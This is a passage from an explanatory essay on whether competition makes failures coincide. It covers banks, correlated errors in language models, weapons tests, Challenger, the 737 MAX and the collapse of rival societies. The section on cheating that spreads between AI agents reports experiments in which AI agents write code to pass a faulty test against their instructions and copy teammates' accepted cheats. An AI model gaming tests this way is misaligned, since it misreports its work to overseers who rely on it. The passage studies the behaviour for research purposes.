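| One holds only farm loans, the other only shipping loans | 5% | 0.25% | 9.75% |
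| One holds 75% farm and 25% shipping loans, the other the reverse | 1.9% | 0.4% | 3.3% |
| Both hold half of each | 1% | 1% | 1% |

Each bank is safest with the even mix, whatever the other does. If both choose it, each is one-fifth as likely to fail, but the chance that both fail together quadruples. The contrast is sharper when failures are rarer. If a bank with only one asset failed in 0.1 percent of years, the even mix would make each bank about 160 times less likely to fail and a joint failure about six times as likely.

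The even mix is still best for society if losing both banks costs less than about 5 times as much as losing one. If it costs about 5 to 40 times as much, the uneven mixes are best. Beale and colleagues similarly suggest that regulators could reward banks for diversifying in different ways.

The problem is an externality: each bank ignores the extra damage to others if it fails at the same time as its neighbor. Rivalry does not contribute to this result, since neither bank gains when the other fails, and a bank without competitors would also choose the even mix.

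### Banks that choose different risks

Real banks that face more competition seem to have less similar risks. Anginer, Demirguc-Kunt and Zhu (2014), in *How does competition affect bank systemic risk?*, studied about 1,900 listed banks in 63 countries between 1997 and 2009. They measured competition with the Lerner index, a bank's markup over marginal cost as a fraction of its price, which is low when competition is strong. They estimated how each bank's risk of default changed over time, and how much of that change they could predict from the other banks in the same country.

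Banks that faced more competition had risks that were less correlated with those of other banks. Anginer and colleagues conclude that competition encourages banks to take more varied risks, which makes the banking system less fragile. This is compatible with the finding that easier entry made nineteenth-century US banks riskier, because that finding concerned the failure of individual banks.

However, a bank can look less connected to the others on this measure even though a national crisis would hit it just as hard. Suppose half of the variation in a bank's risk comes from causes that affect every bank. If competition leads the bank to take additional risks of its own and the total variation doubles, the common causes explain only a quarter of it. The comparison also doesn't rule out other explanations, such as better supervision in countries with more competition.

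The effect of competition may depend on how banks raise money. In *Banking Competition and Stability*, Freixas and Ma (2014) use a simple model to show that competition can have different effects on the riskiness of banks' assets, their solvency, their access to cash and the stability of the whole system. Much depends on whether banks rely on insured deposits or uninsured wholesale borrowing. They suggest that competition might increase stability among traditional banks, which keep the loans they make.

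In principle, competition could make firms either more alike or less alike. A lender that serves borrowers its rivals ignore can charge more. But a lender that stays out of a boom may lose business to those that join it. Its managers may also prefer to be wrong along with everyone else, because shareholders judge them against their rivals and governments are more likely to rescue banks when many fail at once. Even banks that did not compete might make similar bets in the hope of a rescue.

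### Rival AI models that make the same mistakes

AI researchers call this kind of similarity "monoculture", after the farming practice of planting a single crop, which one disease can wipe out. The argument goes back to *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021), which showed that decision-makers who all adopt the same algorithm can be worse off as a group because they make the same mistakes, even if that algorithm is more accurate than any alternative they have.

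Different companies' language models also make many of the same mistakes. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) used two public collections of answers to multiple-choice questions. For each pair of models, they counted how often the two gave the same wrong answer on questions that both got wrong.

| Collection | Models | Questions | Same wrong answer | Expected if models picked wrong answers at random |
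|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helm | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |
| Hugging Face | 349 | 12,032 | 42% | 13% |

Two models from the same company agreed more often than two from different companies, by about 7 percentage points on Hugging Face and 2 on Helm after adjusting for other features. More accurate models also made more similar mistakes, even when they came from different companies. One pair, from Google and a company called Writer, had no publicly stated connection but gave the same answer to 99.9 percent of the questions that both got wrong.

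Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, used a measure that adjusts for accuracy, since two good models often agree simply because both are right:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

For example, if two independent models each get 70 percent of questions right and each question has ten possible answers, they will agree about 50 percent of the time. Both will be right 49 percent of the time and will give the same wrong answer by chance another 1 percent. If they actually agree 75 percent of the time, κ is 0.5. The full measure also accounts for the probability each model assigns to each answer. Goel and colleagues compared 130 models with others of similar accuracy from different developers and found that κ was higher among the more accurate ones.

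These baselines may exaggerate the connection, because some questions are harder than others. For example, two unconnected models might each get 95 percent of easy questions right and 45 percent of hard ones. On a test with equal numbers of easy and hard questions, each would be wrong 30 percent of the time. A baseline that ignores difficulty would give a joint error rate of 9 percent, but both models would be wrong on about 15 percent of the questions.

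Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026) re-examined the same two collections in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, this time estimating each question's difficulty. The excess correlation shrank substantially, and for some pairs it became slightly negative. Goel and colleagues had thought difficulty was not an important explanation, because models were only slightly more alike on harder questions.

But adjusting for difficulty can also hide a real connection, because researchers have to estimate a question's difficulty from the models' answers. When Jo and colleagues analyzed only OpenAI's models, which probably share much of their design and training, the correlation almost disappeared, because any question that all the models missed counted as hard. It reappeared as the researchers added other companies' models. They conclude that they cannot tell from the Helm data which explanation is right.

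Questions that are hard for every model would cause shared mistakes even if the developers did not compete, so testing the claim about competition requires knowing why the models fail together. Someone who just needs at least one of several models to work may not care about the reason.

Other measurements from 2026 vary widely, even for models from the same two companies. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters, and the correlation between Claude and Gemini was 0.74. But in *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026), which used 62 tasks, the correlation between Claude and Gemini was only 0.12, while a group of other models had an average of 0.90.

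Models of different types may share fewer mistakes. *Replicability, Reproducibility, and Robustness in Political and Social Science Research* (2026) compared models that sorted documents into categories. In two of the tasks, RoBERTa, an older kind of model that does not generate text, and a newer generative model both misclassified 24 to 27 percent of the documents that at least one of them got wrong. Generative models shared more of their mistakes with each other. If the mistakes had been unrelated, the overlap would have been 12 or 13 percent.

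Buying systems from different suppliers may help less than one would expect. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, tested how often two models both accept a false claim. If each accepts a fraction p of false claims and their errors have a correlation of ρ, both accept a fraction

p² + ρp(1 − p)

Gorbett and colleagues tested 15 open models by training simple classifiers to read the models' judgments from their internal activity. The correlation between two models was 0.36 if they came from the same family and 0.26 if they came from different families. But the share of false claims that both models accepted was only slightly lower for pairs from different families, at 8.9 percent compared with 9.8. With another type of classifier, it was slightly higher for those pairs, at 8.9 percent compared with 8.4. Gorbett and colleagues also cite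 a study by Kohli in which a panel of nine leading models provided only about two votes' worth of independent information.

By the same formula, a given correlation multiplies the rate of shared errors more when errors are rare. With a correlation of 0.3, two models that are each wrong 10 percent of the time are wrong together 3.7 times as often as independent models would be. If each is wrong only 0.1 percent of the time, the multiple is about 300. However, these studies measured mistakes on ordinary questions and tasks, and rare, dangerous failures may be more or less correlated than those mistakes.

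Kim and colleagues simulated how shared judgments could affect job applicants. Each employer used a language model to rank applicants for the same job and interviewed the top quarter. If 20 employers all used the same model, 75 percent of applicants would get no interviews. When each employer picked a model at random, about 20 percent got none, compared with 0.3 percent if the employers ranked applicants randomly. Some of the applicants who got no interviews may have been poorly qualified, so mistakes may not explain the whole difference.

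In *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, Hedden and Raghavan (2026) doubt that monoculture makes people more likely to be rejected everywhere, and argue that it is less of a problem than critics think. Their argument concerns decisions such as hiring and lending, not accidents.

### When rivals earn more by being different

Competition can also make AI systems' output more varied. *Competition and Diversity in Generative AI* (Raghavan, 2024) models two producers who each use the same AI tool to make one of two kinds of content, worth 3 and 2. If both make the same kind, they split its value.

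A producer without a rival would always make the kind worth 3. With a rival, each makes it 80 percent of the time, because both kinds are then worth 1.8 on average. The two producers match 68 percent of the time, instead of always. Their combined value would be highest if each made the kind worth 3 only 60 percent of the time, and they would then match 52 percent of the time. Raghavan proves that more rivals, or a larger penalty for matching, lead to more variety in this model, but never to more than is best for society.

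He tested these predictions by having six small language models play Scattergories, a word game in which players name something that fits a category and starts with a given letter. Players who gave the same answer shared the points. As the number of players rose, models scored better with more random answers, even though the randomness caused more mistakes. The best model also depended on the number of players. Llama 3.1 gave valid answers 92 percent of the time when playing alone, compared with 68 percent for Phi 3.5, but Phi 3.5 scored better against many rivals because its valid answers were more varied.

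The pressure to differ disappears when there is no penalty for being alike. Raghavan gives the example of teachers who use AI to write homework problems. They have little reason to make their problems different from other teachers' unless similarity hurts them, such as when another teacher has published the solutions.

Companies may face no market penalty for having the same safety flaws as their competitors. Customers may pay for a chatbot that writes differently from another because they can see the difference. They usually can't see that two chatbots share a weakness, so neither company earns more by having a different weakness. A customer who used one company's model to check another's would have a reason to pay for models that fail independently, but would first need a way to measure that independence.

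AI models may also be slow to diverge from each other when divergence is rewarded. *When Shippers Become Algorithms* (2026) describes an experiment by Ballestero and colleagues in which people chose differently from each other when the payoffs rewarded it, but language models' choices remained as similar as before.

### Cheating that spreads between AI agents

Systems can also fail together because one influences another. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, studied how cheating spreads among AI agents, models that carry out tasks using software tools. Across 17 experiments, 20,111 agents each received a programming problem with a faulty test that no correct program could pass. The instructions forbade writing code just to satisfy the test, so an honest agent had to fail the test or report it.

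Most of the experiments used GPT-5.6 Luna. When its agents worked alone, 7 percent cheated. In teams that shared a record of their work, 94 percent cheated if they could see a teammate's cheat labeled as accepted, compared with 4 percent if they saw only honest work. Rejecting the cheat gave only partial protection. An AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents who then saw them in the record also cheated.

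Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents and planted one cheater in each. Every agent could see the unlabeled work of six neighbors. When honest agents stayed silent, the share of cheaters grew from 11 percent in the first round after the planted cheat to 30 percent three rounds later. Warnings from honest agents held it to 12 percent. Across the networks, 44 percent of agents with a cheating neighbor cheated, compared with 2 percent of the others.

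A shared design cannot explain this pattern by itself, because the same model rarely cheated when it had no example to follow. But it probably helped the cheating spread, since all the agents in the networks were copies of one model and had the same weakness. In a separate experiment, Claude Opus 5.5 saw an accepted cheat in 84 cases and reported the faulty test every time. Including some agents like that in a network might have contained the cheating. The spread also had limits, since none of the 3,055 agents in the networks cheated when they moved on to a second problem.

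The agents were teammates, so the experiments do not show that competition spreads misconduct. Rival companies would normally keep such records private, so misconduct could not spread this way. The companies' agents could still influence each other through anything they all read, such as a public code repository.

### Where the connections come from

Competitors can fail together because they share a component, because they have copied the same flaw, or because one failure triggers another. The number of joint failures isn't enough to tell which of these is responsible. If two firms fail together about once in 500 years, they may both depend on a part that breaks that often, or each may have a 1 percent chance of failing by itself each year and a 10 percent chance of causing the other to fail when it does. Buying different parts would help in the first case, and cutting the connection between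 the firms would help in the second.

Firms usually share components to save money. If a component costs $1 billion to develop, five firms save $4 billion by buying the same one instead of each developing their own. Five public agencies that did not compete would have the same reason to share. Price competition can increase the pressure to share, because a firm that pays for its own design may have to charge more. But merging the five firms would not restore a variety of designs, since a monopolist would also have little reason to develop five. Similarly, AI developers would probably train on much of the same public text even without rivals.

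Rivalry more directly encourages copying, because copying helps a firm that is behind catch up. *Exposing Vulnerability Monoculture Through Systemic Adversarial Robustness* (2026) notes that developers routinely train open models on the outputs of a few leading models, and warns that this can pass on those models' flaws. However, competition also gives leading developers a reason to keep their methods secret, while developers who do not compete may share theirs freely.

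Rivals can also copy each other's haste, as some players seem to have done in Fernández Domingos and Han's race experiment. Competition clearly causes this copying, but the copying may do little to make failures coincide. For example, two firms might each run a 0.2 percent risk of failure in calm years and a 1.8 percent risk in years of intense racing, with calm and intense years equally common. If their failures are otherwise independent, both will fail in the same year about once in 6,100 years, compared with once in 10,000 if each ran a constant 1 percent risk. Shared haste would matter more if it led both firms to skip the same test and miss the same flaw.

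One firm's failure can trigger another's if the firms are connected, for example by loans or by alliances like those in Ormerod and Colbaugh's simulation. Rivals have some reason to avoid such ties, and a firm often gains customers when a rival fails. But one firm's failure can damage its competitors' reputations. When a bank fails, for instance, frightened depositors may withdraw money from other banks.

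When one developer's failure is enough to cause a shared catastrophe, variety among developers does not protect against it. Variety can even raise the chance that at least one developer fails if they make different mistakes, as in the unilateralist's curse.

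## Weapons tests, a space shuttle and an airliner

When one developer's failure can harm everyone, it matters a great deal how that developer responds to warnings. Historical records can show this in more detail than accident rates can. In the four cases below, participants and investigators recorded who noticed a rare risk and what the people in charge did about it. Three of the four developers had a serious rival.

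### Whether an atomic bomb could ignite the air

In 1942, American physicists believed they were racing Germany to build an atomic bomb. One of them, Edward Teller, asked a small group in Berkeley whether the heat of an explosion could make nitrogen nuclei in the air fuse, releasing enough energy to spread the reaction through the atmosphere. Robert Oppenheimer took the question to his superior, Arthur Compton. Hans Bethe worked on the problem while Oppenheimer was away and found such a reaction "incredibly unlikely," according to an interview with him that Horgan published in *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth*.

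Compton described his reasoning in a 1959 interview with the novelist Pearl Buck. According to Nautilus, he had decided that the project should continue only if the calculated chance of destroying the world was below three in a million, and the physicists' estimate met that limit. Horgan gives the figure as one in three million, which is nine times smaller. Bethe wrote that Buck had "completely misunderstood" Compton and that there was "no chance whatever" of igniting the atmosphere.

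If the limit was real, it was not obviously reckless. About 2.3 billion people were alive in 1945, so a risk of three in a million amounts to roughly 7,000 expected deaths, fewer than the war caused on an average day. Someone who also counted future generations would have wanted a much lower limit.

A calculated risk this small matters less than the chance that the calculation is wrong. Polborn points out that any single model of the explosion gives a probability of either 0 or 1, so the risk depended on whether the physicists had chosen the right model. Suppose there was a 1 in 1,000 chance that they had made a serious error, and a 1 percent chance of ignition if they had. The possibility of error would then add a risk of 10 in a million, more than three times Compton's limit.

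Polborn suggests that a realistic estimate of the total risk might have been 1 percent. That seems too high, because the physicists later guarded against errors by exaggerating the danger. Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* quotes a 1946 report by three Manhattan Project scientists, who found that the air would always lose more energy through radiation than the reactions produced. They had assumed that nitrogen reacted very easily, so only a very large error in the reaction rate would have changed the answer. Even so, after the United States had already exploded several atomic bombs, they wrote that their argument was complex, lacked a satisfactory experimental basis and needed further work.

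The Germans may have worried about something similar. Polborn quotes the memoir of Albert Speer, Hitler's armaments minister, who recalled that the physicist Werner Heisenberg could not say for certain that a chain reaction would stay under control. According to Speer, Hitler was "plainly not delighted" by the thought of turning the earth into "a glowing star." Polborn believes this contributed to Hitler's decision not to pursue a bomb. If so, one of the two rivals held back partly because of the risk. But Speer was writing decades later, and he also attributed the decision to the physicists' estimate that a bomb would take at least three or four years.

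The race with Germany explains why the American project was in a hurry but not why it went ahead with the first test in July 1945, because Germany had surrendered ten weeks earlier. The United States was still at war with Japan, but no rival was close to having a bomb. The physicists also examined the danger, so this case is poor evidence that racing developers neglect rare catastrophes.

### Castle Bravo

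In March 1954, nuclear scientists seriously underestimated the power of Castle Bravo, a hydrogen bomb that the United States tested at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific. According to the Nuclear Weapon Archive, they had predicted an explosion of 6 megatons, with a range of 4 to 8, but the actual figure was 15. Fallout spread over 7,000 square miles and reached the crew of a Japanese fishing boat, as described in Los Alamos National Laboratory's *66 years ago*. Kunkle and Ristvet (2013) report in *Castle Bravo* that about 665 islanders received excessive doses of radiation.

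The usual explanation is that the designers overlooked a reaction in lithium-7, one of the two forms of lithium in the bomb's fuel. They supposedly treated it as almost inert, although fast neutrons can turn it into tritium, which makes the explosion more powerful. Polborn repeats this explanation and mistakenly calls Bravo the first hydrogen bomb test. The United States had already tested a hydrogen bomb called Mike in 1952, and Bravo was its first test of one with solid fuel.

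Bates and Chadwick (2024) argue in *Lithium Neutron Cross Sections During the Manhattan Project* that the lithium explanation is also wrong. Modern computer codes at Los Alamos, where they work, show that lithium-7 added little to Bravo's power, and colleagues at the Livermore laboratory got similar results with their own codes. Scientists in early 1954 did greatly underestimate how much tritium lithium-7 produces, and Los Alamos raised its figure more than sixfold within months of the test, but a correct figure would not have fixed the prediction. Bates and Chadwick suspect that the calculations had other flaws, perhaps in how materials under extreme conditions were represented, and think the real reason may never be known.

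This makes Bravo an even better example of Polborn's point about wrong models. The yield was almost twice the top of the predicted range, and seventy years later the experts still could not explain the difference.

This time the United States was competing with the Soviet Union, which had tested its first atomic bomb in 1949. President Truman responded in January 1950 by speeding up work on hydrogen bombs, against the advice of a scientific committee led by Oppenheimer. Brookings' *Castle Bravo* explains that by 1954 the United States wanted a hydrogen bomb that aircraft could carry. The race therefore explains why the test took place, but not so easily why the precautions were poor.

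Before the Mike test, Kunkle and Ristvet report, planners expected a yield of 10 megatons but allowed for an outside possibility of 50. They removed all their staff from the test atoll and moved the people of the nearest inhabited atoll onto a ship. Before the Bravo test, officials left people on the atolls of Rongelap, Utirik and Rongerik, and evacuated them only after the fallout arrived. The United States was racing the Soviet Union at the time of both tests. The success of the earlier test may have made the planners overconfident. They also had less to lose than the islanders, who bore much of the harm and had no say in the test.

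### The Challenger launch

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch on January 28, 1986, killing its crew of seven. Hot gas had leaked through a joint in one of its booster rockets because rubber seals called O-rings had not closed the joint properly in the cold.

Roger Boisjoly, an engineer at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, warned in July 1985 that a failure of the joint could cost lives. The night before the launch, he and his colleagues advised against flying at an O-ring temperature below 53 degrees Fahrenheit, the lowest on any earlier flight. NASA managers objected, and Thiokol's managers overruled their engineers. The presidential commission that investigated the accident, chaired by William Rogers, concluded that Thiokol's managers had done so to accommodate a major customer.

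Gas had damaged the O-rings on seven of the previous 24 flights. Every shuttle had returned safely, and managers came to treat the damage as acceptable, a process that the sociologist Diane Vaughan later called the normalization of deviance. The physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the commission, found that estimates of the chance of losing a shuttle on any one flight ranged from about 1 in 100, mostly among engineers, to 1 in 100,000 among managers. Even if the engineers were right, the chance of completing 24 flights without a loss was 79 percent, so the safe flights were only weak evidence for the managers' estimate.

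NASA was under pressure to keep to its schedule. It had flown nine missions in 1985 and planned to reach 24 a year by 1990. The commission attributed much of this pressure to the country's reliance on the shuttle as its main way of reaching space.

NASA and Thiokol faced some competition. Europe's Ariane rocket competed with the shuttle to launch commercial satellites, and NASA had been considering a second supplier of boosters, which may have made Thiokol more eager to please. However, no rival would have gained much if NASA had waited a few days for warmer weather. An organization can therefore neglect a known danger without being in a close race, although we can't tell from this case whether a race would have made the neglect worse.

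### The Boeing 737 MAX

Boeing's rival, Airbus, was selling the A320neo, an updated airliner with more efficient engines. In July 2011 American Airlines, a longtime Boeing customer, ordered 260 Airbus jets. Boeing soon decided to put new engines on its existing 737 instead of designing a new aircraft. An industry analyst estimated that this would cost about $3 billion, compared with $10 billion for a new aircraft, according to the House Transportation Committee's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020).

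The new engines were larger and sat in a different position, which could make the aircraft less stable in some conditions. To correct this, Boeing added software called MCAS that could push the nose down automatically. The aircraft had two sensors measuring its angle to the oncoming air, but MCAS relied on only one at a time. In October 2018 and March 2019, false readings repeatedly triggered the software on two flights, and both aircraft crashed, killing 346 people in total.

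Boeing had received several warnings. In a 2012 simulator test, one of its pilots took more than 10 seconds to respond when MCAS activated unexpectedly, and described the result as "catastrophic." Federal guidelines assume that pilots respond within four seconds. In 2015 an employee asked whether a single failed sensor could cause a problem with MCAS, but Boeing kept the design.

The evidence that competition influenced Boeing is strongest for pilot training. Airlines that already flew 737s could save money if their pilots did not need simulator sessions for the new version, which gave them a reason to choose it over an Airbus. Boeing had agreed to cut the price of each aircraft it sold to Southwest Airlines by at least $1 million if regulators required such sessions. In 2013 employees planned to present MCAS as an addition to an existing system, because calling it a new function might lead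 to more training and a stricter review by regulators. Managers also rejected an additional airspeed indicator that year, partly because it might have required simulator training.

Program leaders kept a countdown clock in their conference room, and in 2012 Boeing cut 2,000 hours of testing of the aircraft's electronics to save money. The committee's staff concluded that pressure to compete with the A320neo had put passengers at risk.

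The staff also described causes that had little to do with Airbus. Current and former employees said that Boeing had gradually put financial goals ahead of engineering after its 1997 merger with McDonnell Douglas, long before the A320neo existed. Between 2013 and 2019 Boeing spent $43.1 billion buying back its own shares, over four times the estimated cost of developing a new aircraft, so competition had not left it short of money. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) let Boeing employees check designs on its behalf, and 39 percent of those who answered a 2016 survey felt "undue pressure." Maintenance may also have played a part, since Indonesian investigators found that photographs supposedly showing a sensor repair before the first crash were of a different aircraft.

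The committee's Democratic staff wrote the report, and its Republican members called it "partisan," according to Airline Weekly's *737 MAX Accidents 'Horrific Culmination' of Boeing, FAA Missteps, House Says*. Much of the evidence comes from Boeing's own documents, so the charge of partisanship is a better reason to question how the staff ranked the causes than to doubt the events.

Competition seems to explain Boeing's hurry and its wish to avoid extra training. It less clearly explains why MCAS relied on one sensor, because the aircraft already carried a second, which Boeing decided to connect to MCAS after the crashes. Relying on one sensor also hurt Boeing badly, as regulators grounded the aircraft for more than 18 months. A company that had judged the danger correctly would probably have used both sensors from the start, so both misjudgment and incentives probably contributed.

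### Choosing cases by how they ended

On the night before the Challenger launch, engineers and managers looked for a link between temperature and O-ring damage, but they compared only the flights that had damage. They saw no clear pattern, because damage had occurred on both warm and cold days. The Rogers Commission included the flights without damage and found that damage had occurred on three of the 20 flights at 66 degrees Fahrenheit or above and on all four at 63 degrees or below.

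Studying only disasters and near-disasters can mislead historians in the same way. Suppose that 10 out of 1,000 projects end in disaster, and eight of those 10 had close rivals. Whether this is evidence against racing depends on how many of the other 990 projects also had close rivals.

| Projects with close rivals | Projects without | Disaster rate with rivals | Disaster rate without |
|---|---|---|---|
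| 800 | 200 | 1% | 1% |
| 500 | 500 | 1.6% | 0.4% |

Rivalry makes no difference in the first row, but in the second, projects with rivals are four times as likely to end in disaster. Someone who examined only the 10 disasters could not tell these situations apart.

Races that end safely attract much less investigation. Airbus was in the same race as Boeing, and the A320neo had no comparable crashes in its first years. In 2020 several companies raced to develop a COVID-19 vaccine, and nine chief executives publicly promised not to seek approval until large trials had shown their vaccines were safe and effective. Airbus was ahead and vaccine makers faced strict regulators, so neither example proves that racing is harmless. But a sample without such cases would make racing look more dangerous than it is. The sample is also biased in the other direction, because nobody would be left to study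 a race that had destroyed the world.

To get a fair sample, researchers would first list projects without considering how they ended, such as every new airliner since 1960. The list would need to include projects with and without close rivals. Researchers would have to define in advance what counts as a race and as a neglected warning, and ideally they would judge each project's decisions without knowing the outcome.

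They would also need equally good records for every project, which may be the hardest requirement to meet. The House committee received about 600,000 pages on the 737 MAX from Boeing, the FAA and others. Nobody has searched the files of airliners with uneventful records as thoroughly, so it is unclear how many of those projects also had countdown clocks, shortened tests or engineers whose questions led to no action.

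Counting disasters would still require a very large sample. If a close rival doubled the chance of disaster from 1 to 2 percent per project, researchers would need about 2,300 projects with rivals and 2,300 without to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5 percent significance level. They could instead match each disaster with several similar projects that ended safely, and compare what share of each group had close rivals.

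Researchers could also study decisions instead of disasters. If managers overruled a serious safety objection in 20 percent of projects without rivals and 40 percent of projects with rivals, about 80 projects of each kind would be enough to detect the difference. This would show whether competition makes developers less willing to listen to warnings, but researchers would still have to estimate how often ignoring a warning leads to a catastrophe.

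## Whether rival societies collapse together

Archaeologists study a much longer record than any industry's, and it includes groups of rival states that seem to have broken down at about the same time. In *The Collapse of Complex Societies* (1988), the archaeologist Joseph Tainter argued that the states' rivalry helps explain why they collapsed together.

### States that could not step back

Tainter defines collapse as a society's rapid loss of much of its complexity, such as its officials, specialists and central control. Societies solve problems by adding complexity, and they usually try the easiest solutions first, so later additions take more resources and achieve less. In Tainter's modern example, removing all the organic waste from a sugar-processing plant costs 100 times as much as removing 30 percent of it. As returns fall, a society has less in reserve for emergencies, and the people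 who support its complexity may be better off without it.

A state with strong neighbors can't simplify, because a rival would take it over. It has to match its rivals' spending even when doing so makes nobody safer. Tainter argues that such states become exhausted together, leaving none strong enough to absorb the rest. The Byzantine and Ottoman empires, by contrast, gradually lost territory to their competitors and never collapsed in his sense.

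Tainter's main example is the Maya cities of the southern lowlands, in and around what is now Guatemala. They had no large standing armies, so in his view they deterred attackers partly with huge buildings and with art that showed the torture of prisoners. He calls this an "art race." The peasants who supported it were poorly nourished, and their health got worse. The number of centers that put up dated monuments fell from 19 in the year 790 to 12 in 810 and three in 830.

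That is too fast to be a coincidence. If centers lasted 200 years on average and ended independently, about 16 of the 19 would still have been active after 40 years. Their endings were connected, though not necessarily by competition.

Tainter's own account suggests an alternative, that a shared weakness may come first and cause both the rivalry and the joint collapse. Neighboring Maya cities had similar land, so their harvests tended to fail at the same time. A hungry city could not buy food from its neighbors then, but it could raid them. Tainter also cites a study of peoples along the Colorado River, where environmental zones run from north to south. Groups there formed alliances to the east and west, with people whose harvests differed from theirs, and competed to the north and south with people whose harvests failed when theirs did.

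Drought is another possible cause. The economist Robin Hanson (2007), in *Catastrophe, Social Collapse, and Human Extinction*, cites research suggesting that a century of reduced rain, including three droughts, drove the Maya from their cities. Tainter objects to such explanations because complex societies routinely survive disasters, so one must still explain why a particular disaster was fatal. His point is fair, but a severe enough drought could have ruined neighboring cities together whether or not they were rivals. Distressed cities also raided others, which would have spread the damage.

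### What archaeologists dispute

Some archaeologists deny that the Maya collapsed. E-International Relations quotes Jeremy Sabloff as writing in 1986 that there was "no overall collapse" but a major realignment among the Maya states. Yet Tainter cites a 1986 work by Sabloff when he describes these states as collapsing within a few decades of each other.

The evidence fits both descriptions. Estimates of the southern population's decline range from 1 million people over a century to more than 2.5 million over 75 years, though some of these people may have moved away. But the Puuc cities in the north continued to thrive. At Barton Ramie, in Belize, people had lived on 65 of the rural house mounds that archaeologists examined, and they still lived on 62 of them after the nearby center fell. Between 830 and 909, minor centers put up 65 percent of the region's monuments, and many of these centers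 had never put one up before.

The evidence for Tainter's other main example, the Mycenaean states of Bronze Age Greece, is thinner. He calls it "possible" that they were caught in the same kind of competition, and infers that they probably gained little from their constant spending on defense. In *Understanding Collapse*, Middleton rejects the search for a single economic, social or environmental model of collapse.

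Tainter's definition of collapse also creates a problem for his theory. If one of several rivals fails and a neighbor absorbs it, he counts this as a change of regime. He calls it a collapse only when all the rivals fail. By this definition, rivals can only collapse together, so a list of collapsed rivals cannot show that rivalry makes failures coincide. A fair test would also count the states that failed alone.

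Many rivalries did not end in mutual collapse. China's Warring States competed until one of them, Qin, conquered the others. European states have competed for most of the last 1,500 years without a general collapse, and Tainter suggests that this competition helped produce participatory government, because peasants who could not escape the state demanded a share in running it. He attributes the different outcomes partly to how much a state could gain by conquest. The winner in China gained vast lands and populations, while a Mycenaean state that defeated its neighbor gained little.

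Samuel Arbesman found in *The Life-Spans of Empires* (2011) that an empire's risk of ending did not depend on its age. In *The vulnerability of aging states* (2023), Marten Scheffer and colleagues found that, across hundreds of premodern states, the risk rose steeply for about two centuries and then levelled off. This pattern fits Tainter's falling returns, but it would also fit growing inequality or environmental damage. Both studies relate a state's survival to its age but not to the number or strength of its rivals, so they can't show whether competition made states fail together.

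### Why the largest collapses matter most

Tainter thought any future collapse would be global, because every country now has neighbors or allies that could take it over or rescue it. If he is right, competition makes collapses rarer but much larger.

Whether that is a good exchange depends on how losses grow with size. Hanson's 2007 paper considers disasters whose severity follows a power law, in which the chance that a disaster exceeds severity s is

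P(S > s) = k·s^(−α)

Here k sets how common such disasters are, and α sets how quickly they become rarer as they get worse. When α is below 1, larger disasters account for more of the expected harm than smaller ones, because their size more than makes up for their rarity. The table uses the values of α that Hanson collected for deaths.

| Type of disaster | α | If deaths are ten times higher, the disaster is rarer by a factor of | Expected deaths change by a factor of |
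|---|---|---|---|
| Terrorist attacks | 1.4 | 25 | 0.4 |
| Floods | 1.35 | 22 | 0.4 |
| Hurricanes | 0.58 | 3.8 | 2.6 |
| Wars and earthquakes | 0.41 | 2.6 | 3.9 |

If the pattern for wars held for even the largest ones, most expected deaths would come from wars that killed a large share of humanity. The conclusion depends heavily on this extrapolation, and Hanson cautions that nobody has data on disasters of that size and that other distributions might fit better.

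Hanson also explains how a society can lose far more than the shock itself destroys. A modern economy needs electricity, water, transport and many other specialized systems, and a long failure of any one can stop the rest. People also behave differently when they doubt that their society will last. His example is a judge who would normally refuse a bribe but takes one when his life is at stake. Others then expect thieves to go unpunished, so they stop investing in anything that someone might steal.

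A world of similar societies could be far more fragile than a world of different ones, as illustrative figures from Hanson suggest. He compares two versions of his model, both based on the pattern of war deaths. If people hardly differ in their ability to survive a disaster, the chance of one that kills everybody is about 1 in 1,000 a year. If they differ a lot, because of where they live or what they have stored, the chance of a disaster that leaves fewer than 100 survivors, which he assumes is too few for humanity to recover, is about 1 in 500,000.

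### Efficiency and fragility

Manheim, in *The Fragile World Hypothesis*, argues that societies become more fragile as they develop technology, because they keep replacing spare capacity with efficiency. Suppose a system needs every one of its N components, and component i fails independently with probability Fᵢ. The chance that the system fails is

1 − (1 − F₁)(1 − F₂)…(1 − F_N)

A system with 20 components that each have a 1 percent chance of failing has an 18 percent chance of failing. With 100 components, the chance is 63 percent. Manheim contrasts an old family farm, which needed little more than a family, a blacksmith and some draft animals, with a modern farm that relies on satellites, computer chips and remote servers. The old farm could also borrow from a neighbor, since many of its troubles did not affect other farms at the same time.

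Manheim argues that firms spend too little on resilience, partly because their losses are limited in the way Shavell described. Competition can also push them to outsource work to the cheapest supplier, and economies of scale may leave only one supplier. After the 2011 tsunami in Japan, carmakers discovered that their suppliers of metallic paint all bought pigment from the same factory, which the tsunami had shut down. Competition had left the carmakers dependent on that factory, although organizations without rivals also share suppliers to save money.

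Manheim adds that moderate spending on safety can make the eventual failure worse. If it prevents small breakdowns, people keep adding connections and discarding older methods, so the next failure affects a larger system that nobody can easily replace. The participants who ran linked power plants in Elga and Oppenheimer's experiment also got no warning from small failures.

The argument is plausible for particular industries, but Manheim supports the claim about civilization mostly with examples. He lists assumptions the claim depends on, including that new technology keeps favoring efficiency over resilience in at least one critical system. Computer networks are a partial exception, since engineers design them to survive failures. In his formula, every component is essential, but people often find substitutes in an emergency.

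### Too little competition

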